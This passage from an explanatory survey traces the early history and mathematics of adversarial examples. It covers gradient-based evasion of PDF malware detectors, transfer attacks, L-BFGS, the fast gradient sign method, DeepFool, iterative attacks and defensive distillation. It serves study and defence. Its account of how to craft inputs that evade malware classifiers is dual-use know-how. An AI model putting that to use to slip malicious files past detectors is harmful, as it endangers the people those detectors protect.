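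Among the other classifiers, mimicry helped the attacker against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, where plain descent had ended in local minima that did not evade detection. It reduced the attacker's success against the linear SVM, because the direct path already worked and the less direct one used up some of the allowed additions.

Without mimicry, an attacker who trained a surrogate on only 100 labelled files evaded the detectors almost as often as one who knew the trained model. Biggio and Roli regard this as the first experiment to show transfer, the success of an adversarial example on a model other than the one it was made for. The setting favoured transfer, because the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier and drew the 100 files from the same collection, but the result still shows that keeping the trained weights secret gave these detectors little protection.

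The experiment is small by later standards. Each test half contains about 250 benign files, and 0.5% of these is one or two files, so the exact position of each curve may depend on very few cases. The collapse of the linear SVM is too large to be explained this way, but the smaller differences between settings are less reliable.

The attack returns a list of keyword counts, and the attacker still has to produce a file with those counts. Biggio and colleagues consider this easy for PDFs, because adding comments raises the /Comment count and adding pages raises the /PageLayout count. For other features, such as short sequences of bytes, it can be hard to find a working file that matches the desired values.

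This difficulty also suggested a defence to them. A malicious file must contain a working exploit, so it can only partly imitate legitimate files. A classifier that draws a tight boundary around the legitimate samples, and treats empty regions as suspicious, would force the attacker to imitate those samples closely. It would probably also block more legitimate files that are unusual.

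## Deep image networks, 2013: the smallest change that alters the label

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found adversarial examples in image networks without intending an attack. In an undated interview with the company Scale AI, he says he discovered them in 2011 but was too lazy to publish them for almost two years. Then Wojciech Zaremba of New York University suggested a joint paper on odd properties of neural networks. Several people who had planned to contribute dropped out, so most of the paper ended up being about adversarial examples.

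Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, has described the experiment in lectures. According to Chadha's lecture notes, *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), Szegedy wanted to understand how an image network worked, so he took a picture of one object and used gradient ascent to try to turn it into another. The network's answer changed but the picture looked the same, which is easy to mistake for a bug. Biggio and Roli, who also rely on a talk by Goodfellow, add that the group had expected the background or the object's shape to change. Both accounts are second-hand. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reports that his earliest written record of the work is an email from 2012.

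### The expectation that failed

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first examines whether single units in a network have a meaning. Researchers used to interpret a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for a common theme. Szegedy and his co-authors did the same with random combinations of units and found equally convincing themes.

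The second part concerns small changes to the input. A good network can recognise an object from a viewpoint whose pixel values are far from those of every training image. People who argued that networks generalise this well also assumed that they generalise over short distances. On this assumption, if ε is small enough, a network should assign a high probability to the correct class for every image x + r with ‖r‖ < ε, because such a small change doesn't alter what the image shows.

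Szegedy and colleagues found that this kind of smoothness does not hold. They could change a network's prediction with perturbations too small to see, and they called the perturbed inputs "adversarial examples". Goodfellow says that he coined the term while helping to write the paper. Szegedy and his manager had earlier planned an article called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", and the paper uses that title as a section heading.

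The meaning of "adversarial example" has since loosened. By 2018 Goodfellow preferred to use the term for any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is not small or the attack fails. He included failed attacks because a classifier's error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% if they were misclassified by definition.

### The attack

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, the attacker looks for the r that solves

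minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to: the label of x + r is l, and x + r is in [0, 1]^m

This is the targeted minimum-norm problem, with r for the perturbation and m for the number of pixel values. Szegedy and colleagues considered it too hard to solve exactly and replaced it with

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r in [0, 1]^m

The attack uses the classifier's associated loss, which for a softmax network is normally the cross-entropy for label l. This objective later proved fragile. The paper's formula uses the unsquared length |r|, while Xu and colleagues and *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for measuring robustness, both use the squared L2 norm.

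The optimiser is L-BFGS. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how it keeps a history of positions and gradients from earlier steps. L-BFGS uses this history to estimate how the function curves, without computing a full matrix of second derivatives, and so chooses better steps than the gradient alone would give. A variant of L-BFGS handles the box constraint.

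The attacker still has to choose c. Szegedy and colleagues write that they use a line search to find the minimum c > 0 for which the solution has label l, but "minimum" looks like a slip. Because c multiplies the distance, a small c penalises distance only weakly, and the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than it needs. The closest adversarial example comes from the largest c that still succeeds.

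The linear example from the first section, with weights (3, −4) and a margin of 2, shows the difference. An L2 perturbation of length s in the best direction lowers the margin to 2 − 5s. If we ignore the box constraint, the attacker minimises

c·s + log(1 + exp(2 − 5s))

where the second term is the cross-entropy for the wrong class. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = (2 + log((5 − c)/c)) / 5 as long as c is below about 4.4. Above that, the best s is 0.

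| c | Length of the best perturbation | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.64 | yes |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | yes |
| 1 | 0.68 | yes |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | yes (exact tie) |
| 4 | 0.12 | no |
| 4.5 | 0 | no |

The true minimum distance is 0.4, and the attacker finds it at c = 2.5. Every positive value below 2.5 also succeeds, so there is no smallest successful c, and the perturbation keeps growing as c approaches zero.

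The same holds for any loss. Take two values c₁ < c₂ with exact solutions r₁ and r₂. Each solution is at least as good as the other for its own c, so

c₁|r₁| + loss₁ ≤ c₁|r₂| + loss₂

c₂|r₂| + loss₂ ≤ c₂|r₁| + loss₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (c₂ − c₁)|r₂| ≤ (c₂ − c₁)|r₁|, so raising c can never make the perturbation longer.

Searching for the smallest c would be correct if c multiplied the loss. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) describes such a search. It starts with its constant C at zero, where there is no distortion and the attack always fails, then increases C exponentially from a very low value until the attack succeeds. It then uses bisection to narrow down the value at which the attack begins to succeed. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by describing the 2013 attack as a search for the c that gives the adversarial example with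 the least distortion.

Szegedy and colleagues add that their method would be exact if the loss were convex, which a deep network's loss is not. For convex losses, the claim holds with two classes, where the method finds the closest adversarial example, as it did above. It can fail with three or more classes. Cross-entropy and the margin can then rank perturbations differently, so the perturbation that lowers the loss most for its size may not be the smallest one that changes the label.

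### Ostriches and digits

The paper's best-known pictures show photographs that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes, classifies correctly. Next to each is an altered copy that looks the same but that AlexNet labels an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues state that they picked the examples at random. They also attacked a network with about a billion weights, trained on about 10 million YouTube images, and caused a car detector built on it to miss cars. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example close to the original.

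*Intriguing properties of neural networks* reports an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 AlexNet images. For the MNIST digit images, it defines distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. If the AlexNet figure uses the same measure, the typical change is about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The MNIST distortions are larger:

| Classifier | Test error without attack | Average minimum distortion |
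|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features, then a linear layer | 1.9% | 0.086 |

(Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights. An autoencoder is a network that learns features by reconstructing its own input.)

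Much of the gap in distortion between MNIST and AlexNet comes from the number of pixels. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its root-mean-square distortion times the square root of the number of values. That square root is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, the size AlexNet takes. A distortion of 0.058 on MNIST is therefore an L2 norm of about 1.6, and 0.0065 on AlexNet is about 2.5. The AlexNet perturbation has the larger norm, but it is spread over so many values that each changes too little to notice.

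At the other end of the table, 0.14 corresponds to an L2 norm of 3.9. Goodfellow cites a real 4 and a real 9 in MNIST that are only 2.83 apart. A perturbation of 3.9 is therefore large enough to turn some digits into others, so it's hard to call it imperceptible based on its norm alone.

The table also suggests that the problem extends beyond deep networks. Fooling the linear classifier with weak weight decay takes an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as for the networks with hidden layers, although the classifier's ordinary test error is more than four times theirs.

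To show that the direction of the change matters more than its size, Szegedy and colleagues compare adversarial digits with digits covered in Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The noisy digits are hardly readable, yet the classifier still gets 51% of them right. With adversarial changes of about 0.06, accuracy is 0%. The attack runs until the label changes, so the 0% means little by itself. The small size of the change is striking, because random noise about sixteen times larger leaves half the labels intact.

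### The same mistakes in other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such precise perturbations depend on accidents of a single training run. They altered the MNIST training images until one classifier got all of them wrong, then gave the same images to the other classifiers.

The effect on other networks was uneven. Images made for the network with 200-unit layers caused an error rate of 20.3% in the network with 100-unit layers, which made no errors on the unaltered images. Images made for the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% in the larger one. They raised the autoencoder's error rate from 0.57% to 2%, but did not raise that of the linear classifier with extreme weight decay, which was 21.1% on these images and 21.2% on the originals.

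The images made for that linear classifier transferred best, and both networks with hidden layers misclassified almost half of them. These images also had the largest distortion, 0.14, but the size of the distortion alone doesn't explain why they transferred so well, since the same networks misclassified only about 5% of images with Gaussian noise of 0.3.

All these classifiers had been trained on the same images. For a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images in half. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. This time the attack altered test images, of which each network misclassifies about 2% without the attack.

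| Images | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B, distortion 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C, distortion 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
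| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations rarely fool a network trained on the other half of the data. Network C misclassifies 5.9% of A's images, slightly more than with noise. When the same perturbations are scaled up to 0.1, C's error rate rises to 43%, while noise of that size still has almost no effect.

This makes sense for a minimum-norm attack, because it stops as soon as it crosses the attacked network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie a little further on. The two networks are more alike in the direction in which they are vulnerable than in the exact distance to the boundary. For an attacker who wants transfer, the table supports Biggio and Roli's advice to aim for a confident error instead of a minimal change.

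All the evidence for transfer comes from MNIST experiments on small networks without convolutions, the sliding filters that AlexNet uses. Szegedy and colleagues say they had no MNIST results for convolutional networks yet, but expected them to behave similarly based on a first qualitative look at AlexNet.

### An early try at a remedy

If different networks share these mistakes, adding the altered images to the training set might produce a better classifier. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a network with two 100-unit hidden layers. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data.

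Training with adversarial examples brought the test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of this size using weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The advantage over dropout is around ten of MNIST's 10,000 test images. The gain depended on generating adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer and using them to train the layers above. Examples for the higher layers seemed to help more than altered images did.

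These figures are error rates on ordinary digits, so they don't show whether a new attack on the retrained network would need a larger perturbation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon, raised the concern in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) that the training might only move the adversarial examples elsewhere.

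### Why would an accurate network do this?

Surprisingly, a network can label 98% of new digits correctly even though nearly every digit has a misclassified neighbour. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be extremely improbable yet dense, so a test set would contain hardly any of them. The rational numbers are similar, because there are rationals arbitrarily close to every real number, but a randomly drawn real number is almost never rational.

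The comparison can't be literally true, because a network's logits are continuous functions of the input. If a wrong class has the highest logit at some point, it also has the highest logit in a small region around that point. Adversarial examples therefore occupy regions with nonzero volume, even if random sampling seldom lands in one.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also gives upper bounds on how much each layer can amplify a change. A layer's Lipschitz constant is a number L such that changing the layer's input by r changes its output by at most L‖r‖. For the eight layers with weights in AlexNet, the upper bounds on this constant range from 2.75 to 11. Their product is roughly 790,000, so in principle a tiny change at the input could become a very large one at the output.

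That bound is a worst case, and real inputs may never come near it. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist. They propose penalising large bounds during training. Shalizi was unpersuaded by the explanation, because a Lipschitz constant describes a function over its whole domain, while the puzzle concerns what happens near particular images.

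He guessed that the network does exactly what it was trained to do. Even 10 million images are sparse in a space with so many dimensions, and training barely constrains how the network behaves between them. His notes also record a suggestion from David Choi, an audience member, that most points in a very high-dimensional region lie close to its surface, so most images would be near some decision boundary whatever the classifier. Neither idea explains why separately trained networks share mistakes.

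### Who was first

Biggio and Roli say the "primary misconception" about their field is that it began in 2014, when the work on deep networks started to attract wide attention. They date it to the spam-filter papers of 2004 and point to a workshop on adversarial machine learning at a major conference in 2007. They are plainly right about the field's age, since by 2013 researchers had been treating evasion as an optimisation problem for nine years.

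In 2013, Biggio and colleagues published a gradient-based attack on nonlinear PDF malware detectors before the Google paper appeared in December. Goodfellow acknowledges this order and calls the two discoveries concurrent. If Szegedy's recollection is correct, he saw the effect in 2011, but he had not published it, so nobody outside his circle could build on it. Carlini's *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning* (2018) cites both papers for the phenomenon.

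Biggio and colleagues had pushed nonlinear detectors into confident errors with changes that could be visible, whereas Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks with excellent test results misclassify images that a person cannot tell from the originals. Earlier researchers working on spam and malware had not predicted this failure and had little reason to look for it.

Credit for first observing transfer is harder to assign. Goodfellow gives it to Szegedy's paper, while Biggio and Roli claim it for the PDF experiment. Biggio and Roli's claim is better supported. None of the surrogates' files were in the target's training set, and the SVM surrogates used a fixed setting instead of copying the target's. The labels came from the target, but Biggio and colleagues note that the true labels gave similar results. The experiment therefore showed transfer between disjoint training sets, with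 a smaller surrogate set than any in Szegedy's paper. Szegedy's paper added transfer between networks of different architectures, and between a network and a linear classifier, with perturbations small enough to go unnoticed.

For some time the two lines of work developed largely separately. In November 2014, Shalizi suggested trying the same kind of attack on a support vector machine, more than a year after Biggio and colleagues had published one.

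## The fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, 2014–2015

The 2013 attack on image networks was slow because it solved a penalised problem repeatedly for each image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wanted to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use during training. They replaced the optimiser with a single formula based on a linear approximation, and argued that its success also showed why adversarial examples exist. A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same approximation to look for the smallest perturbation.

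### The sign step

Let J be the network's cross-entropy loss for the correct label and g its gradient with respect to the input x. If the loss is roughly linear near x, then

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ

The attacker has a budget of ε in the L∞ norm, so they maximise g·δ subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i. Each coordinate has its own limit, which means that the attacker can choose each one separately. The best choice is +ε where g_i is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives

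δ = ε · sign(g), with g·δ = ε‖g‖₁

Goodfellow and his co-authors call this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one backpropagation pass. The method changes a pixel with almost no influence on the loss by as much as the most influential one, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel.

The step is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, and the L∞ solution in the first section's worked example was such a step. The formula does not enforce the box constraint, so an attacker may have to clip the result to valid pixel values.

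### Many tiny changes

The argument about causes starts from a linear score w·x. A sign step changes it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, that is

w·δ = ε · m · n

The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the change in the score can grow with n.

If a linear model has weights of ±0.01 and an attacker changes every input value by 1/255, matching the sign of each change to its weight, the score moves by about 0.03 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and by about 10.5 for the 268,203 values of an Inception image. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score for the larger image typically moves by only about 0.02. For an input with n values, the attack moves the score about √n times as far as random noise of the same size, which is a factor of 518 for the Inception image.

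Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason. Engineers prefer components that behave almost linearly because networks built from them are easier to train. One example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. Their proposal reversed the earlier suspicion that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too nonlinear.

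### The panda and the error rates

Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet labels the original image correctly, but after a sign step with ε = 0.007 it labels it a gibbon with high confidence (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). The familiar illustration amplifies the perturbation, which makes it visible as coloured static. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

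The systematic results come from smaller images. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
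| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network misclassifies around 1% of unaltered MNIST digits. The CIFAR-10 perturbation limit applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with a limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The perturbation allowed on MNIST is large. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7, over four times what the 2013 attack needed against a small network. Goodfellow and his co-authors defend this size because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily. That is a fair defence, but the changes are visible.

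Sign-step examples took little compute to generate, which made it practical to train on them. Half of the training objective was the loss on clean images, and half was the loss on freshly computed sign-step images. This training reduced the maxout network's error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel left the error rate at 86.2%. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given weight vector, so it rarely produces a difficult input.

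### What linearity accounts for

Linearity explains why even classifiers without hidden layers have adversarial examples, which extreme nonlinearity cannot explain. It also suggests why perturbations transfer. If the direction of the change matters more than the exact end point, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and a perturbation made for one network can fool another if it points roughly along that network's gradient. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the sign direction for one digit, the wrong labels did hold over wide ranges of ε.

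Different networks also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and his co-authors guessed that they all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they gave a softmax classifier the examples that had fooled a maxout network. When both models were wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, whose units respond only near a learned centre, the figure was 54.3%.

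The difference fits the hypothesis, but some agreement would arise anyway, because a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, and any competent classifier may detect that resemblance. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of digits perturbed by the sign step, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Attempts to build deeper models of this type resulted in high training error.

### The objection from the size of the score

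Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument leaves out the growth of w·x. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation changes the score by the same fraction as before.

They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so having fifty times as many inputs barely reduced the change an attacker had to make to each pixel.

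Their other counterexample uses two artificial classes of 100 by 100 pixel images. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To move an image to the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which would leave a person unsure of the class too. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

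An answer to the objection about the score comes from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They point out that weights do not keep the same size as the input grows. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of about 1/n so that the unit's output stays at a constant scale. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√n, and a sign step changes the output by roughly

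ε · (1/√n) · n = ε√n

So the effect grows relative to the score, but more slowly than in the 2014 argument. Simon-Gabriel and his co-authors prove this for a wide class of deep networks at initialisation. To check trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The L1 norm of the loss gradient rose linearly with √n, and vulnerability rose with it, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Strong adversarial training weakened the dependence and eventually removed it.

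The two enlargement experiments used different classifiers, so their results don't contradict each other. Suppose each pixel is replaced by k identical copies. A classifier can split the old weight equally among them, which leaves the sum of the absolute weights, and therefore the L∞ distance to the boundary, unchanged. A linear SVM favours this solution because it penalises the squared weights. Ordinary training of a deep network evidently doesn't find an equivalent one. High dimension thus gives an attacker an opportunity whose size depends on the learned weights. The black-and-white images show that the 2014 claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples was too strong.

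Tanay and Griffin have their own explanation for bad weights. Suppose the classifier with weights (3, −4) and a margin of 2 gets a third input that is 0 in every training image, and training happens to give it a weight of 12. The labels it assigns to the training images stay the same, but the L2 norm of the weights rises from 5 to 13, so the distance to the boundary drops from 0.4 to 0.15. They call this boundary tilting, meaning that the boundary leans towards the data along a direction in which the data hardly vary. They found that stronger regularisation, which discourages such needless weights, limits the effect in SVMs.

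Theorists have shown that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for many networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider inputs of length √n. With high probability, the network's output and gradient both have a magnitude of around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n. A step of constant length, only about 1/√n of the input's length, therefore flips the sign of the output. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers. Bubeck and his co-authors regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis, though the theorems don't cover trained networks.

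Research on the causes has continued. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several other candidates, including input patterns that predict the label well but change under tiny perturbations. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggest that networks are vulnerable because they represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think this might be the primary cause but acknowledge that there is no consensus.

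### DeepFool

The sign method needs an ε chosen in advance and gives every image a perturbation of that size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to find the distance from each image to the nearest boundary, which is the minimum-norm problem. Their algorithm, DeepFool, makes a linear approximation of the network around the current image, solves the problem exactly for that approximation, moves the image by the solution, and repeats.

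Let y be the label that the network gives the original image, and write the margin over each other class k as

m_k(x) = z_y(x) − z_k(x)

At the current point x_i, DeepFool does the following:

1. For every k ≠ y, compute the margin m_k(x_i) and its gradient ∇m_k(x_i).
2. Choose the class k with the smallest quotient |m_k(x_i)| / ‖∇m_k(x_i)‖₂, which is the distance to that class's linearised boundary.
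3. Take the step r_i = −m_k(x_i) · ∇m_k(x_i) / ‖∇m_k(x_i)‖₂² and set x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i.
4. Stop when the label changes, and otherwise repeat.

DeepFool computes its step with the L2 formula from the first section, replacing w with the gradient of the margin. For a linear classifier, this gradient is constant, so a single step reaches the nearest boundary.

Landing on the boundary doesn't change the label, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. Suppose the margin at distance s along some line is (3 − s)² − 1, which reaches zero at s = 2. The first three steps have lengths of 1.33, 0.53 and 0.13, and their total of 1.99 is just short of the boundary. Multiplying it by 1.02 gives 2.03, which changes the label. With two classes, DeepFool's steps are Newton's method for finding a root, extended to many input variables. On real networks, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three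 steps.

Other norms require only a different linear formula. In L∞ the step becomes

r_i = −(m_k / ‖∇m_k‖₁) · sign(∇m_k)

which is a gradient sign step on a margin, with a size that the algorithm computes from the margin itself.

DeepFool is greedy because each step takes the shortest path from the current point to a linearised boundary. The sum of the steps may not be the smallest perturbation that changes the original image's class, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors don't guarantee that it is. The algorithm moves towards whichever class is closest, so it works only as an untargeted attack, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes.

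### How much shorter the distances are

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two methods on six networks. They measured the average size of the perturbation relative to the size of the image, using the same norm for both.

| Network | Images | DeepFool, L2 | Sign method, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ | Sign method, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
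| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not reported | not reported |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not reported | not reported |

In L2, the sign method's perturbations are between 3.5 and 25 times as long as DeepFool's. This overstates the sign method's weakness, because it optimises for L∞ and changes nearly every pixel. In L∞, the gap shrinks to a factor of two or three. Part of this remaining gap is also unfair to the sign method, which used a single ε for each network, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images. Even an image whose label would have changed at a tenth of that ε was perturbed by the full amount.

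The comparison with the 2013 attack is fairer, because both methods look for a small L2 perturbation. DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller on all four networks where the team ran both. On the MNIST LeNet, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, the 2013 attack took more than four seconds, and the fast gradient sign method took 20 milliseconds.

The theory of random networks predicts a relative distance of the order of 1/√n, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10, 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour image and 0.036 for MNIST. DeepFool's distances are close to the first two predictions but three to six times as large as the one for MNIST. The theorems don't fix the constant factor, so the close matches may be partly luck.

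An inaccurate distance can mislead a defender. The DeepFool team trained each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network for five more passes on adversarial images alone. With DeepFool's images, the distance to the boundary grew by about 50% on MNIST. With sign-method images it sometimes shrank, and the MNIST LeNet's ordinary test error rose from 1% to 4.4%. They suspected that the perturbations were too large, and doubling or tripling DeepFool's own perturbations did make the resulting network less robust. In another run, the sign method exaggerated the benefit of training on sign-method images and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. (The 2014 experiment, which had found a benefit, mixed clean images into the training.)

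### Repeating the sign step

Iteration can help with the fixed-budget problem as well. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the sign step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x, x_{N+1} = clip( x_N + α · sign(∇J(x_N, y)) )

The clip function moves each pixel back into the range from x − ε to x + ε, and into the valid range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and his co-authors called this procedure the basic iterative method. They set α to 1 brightness level and used slightly more steps than a pixel takes to change by ε, for example 20 steps for ε = 16. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors had followed the same pattern with a different loss and norm.

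They also made a targeted version that lowers the loss for the class with the lowest predicted probability. Because ImageNet has many similar classes, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one-step method roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest budget, ε = 2. Accuracy then stayed about the same until ε = 32 and approached zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy further than the one-step method at every budget below 48. In samples of 102 images, the network still classified 33.3% correctly after one step with ε = 4, 12.7% after the basic iterative method and 9.8% after the least-likely-class attack. Each of these figures comes from a different random sample, so small differences between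 them mean little.

If the network were linear within the budget, the first sign step would already be optimal and recomputing the gradient would not improve the attack. The improvement therefore indicates how far the network departs from linearity at these perturbation sizes. The linear approximation may hold better for smaller perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured vulnerability at 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one brightness level, and found that training against one-step and iterated attacks gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

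Iterative attacks were also less robust to printing and photographing than the one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues printed their adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. At ε = 16, among images that had originally fooled the network, it correctly labelled the photographs of 12.5% of the one-step images, 40.4% of the basic iterative ones and 72.2% of the least-likely-class ones. They think the iterative attacks depend on subtler adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy.

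## Carlini and Wagner's margin loss and defensive distillation, 2016

By late 2015, attackers had several ways to exploit a network's gradients. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence that made those gradients tiny. On MNIST digits, defensive distillation cut the success rate of one attack from about 95% to 0.5%. Less than a year later, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks with this defence. Their most important change was to the quantity that the attack minimises.

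### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a method of compression, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Papernot and colleagues gave both networks the same size, because they wanted robustness instead of compression. The method divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

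A high temperature pulls the probabilities together. Logits of (5, 2, 0) give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at T = 1, but 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the usual labels at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, also at temperature T.
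4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The soft label of a badly written 7 might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to keep the second network from fitting the training images too tightly. They also showed that, for given logits, raising T makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They believed the weights would preserve this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

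They tested the defence with a saliency-map attack, which looks for a perturbation with a small L0 norm. The attack uses gradients to estimate which pixels would raise the target class's score and lower the other classes' scores, changes those pixels by a large amount, and repeats. They counted an attempt as a failure if it needed to change more than 112 values, since people or anomaly detectors might notice a larger change. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

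| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100, only four of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded. The defence lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported a similar result for the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.3, the method fooled an ordinary network on 88% of the MNIST test images, but it fooled a network distilled at T = 100 on less than 1.5%.

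### Where the gradients went

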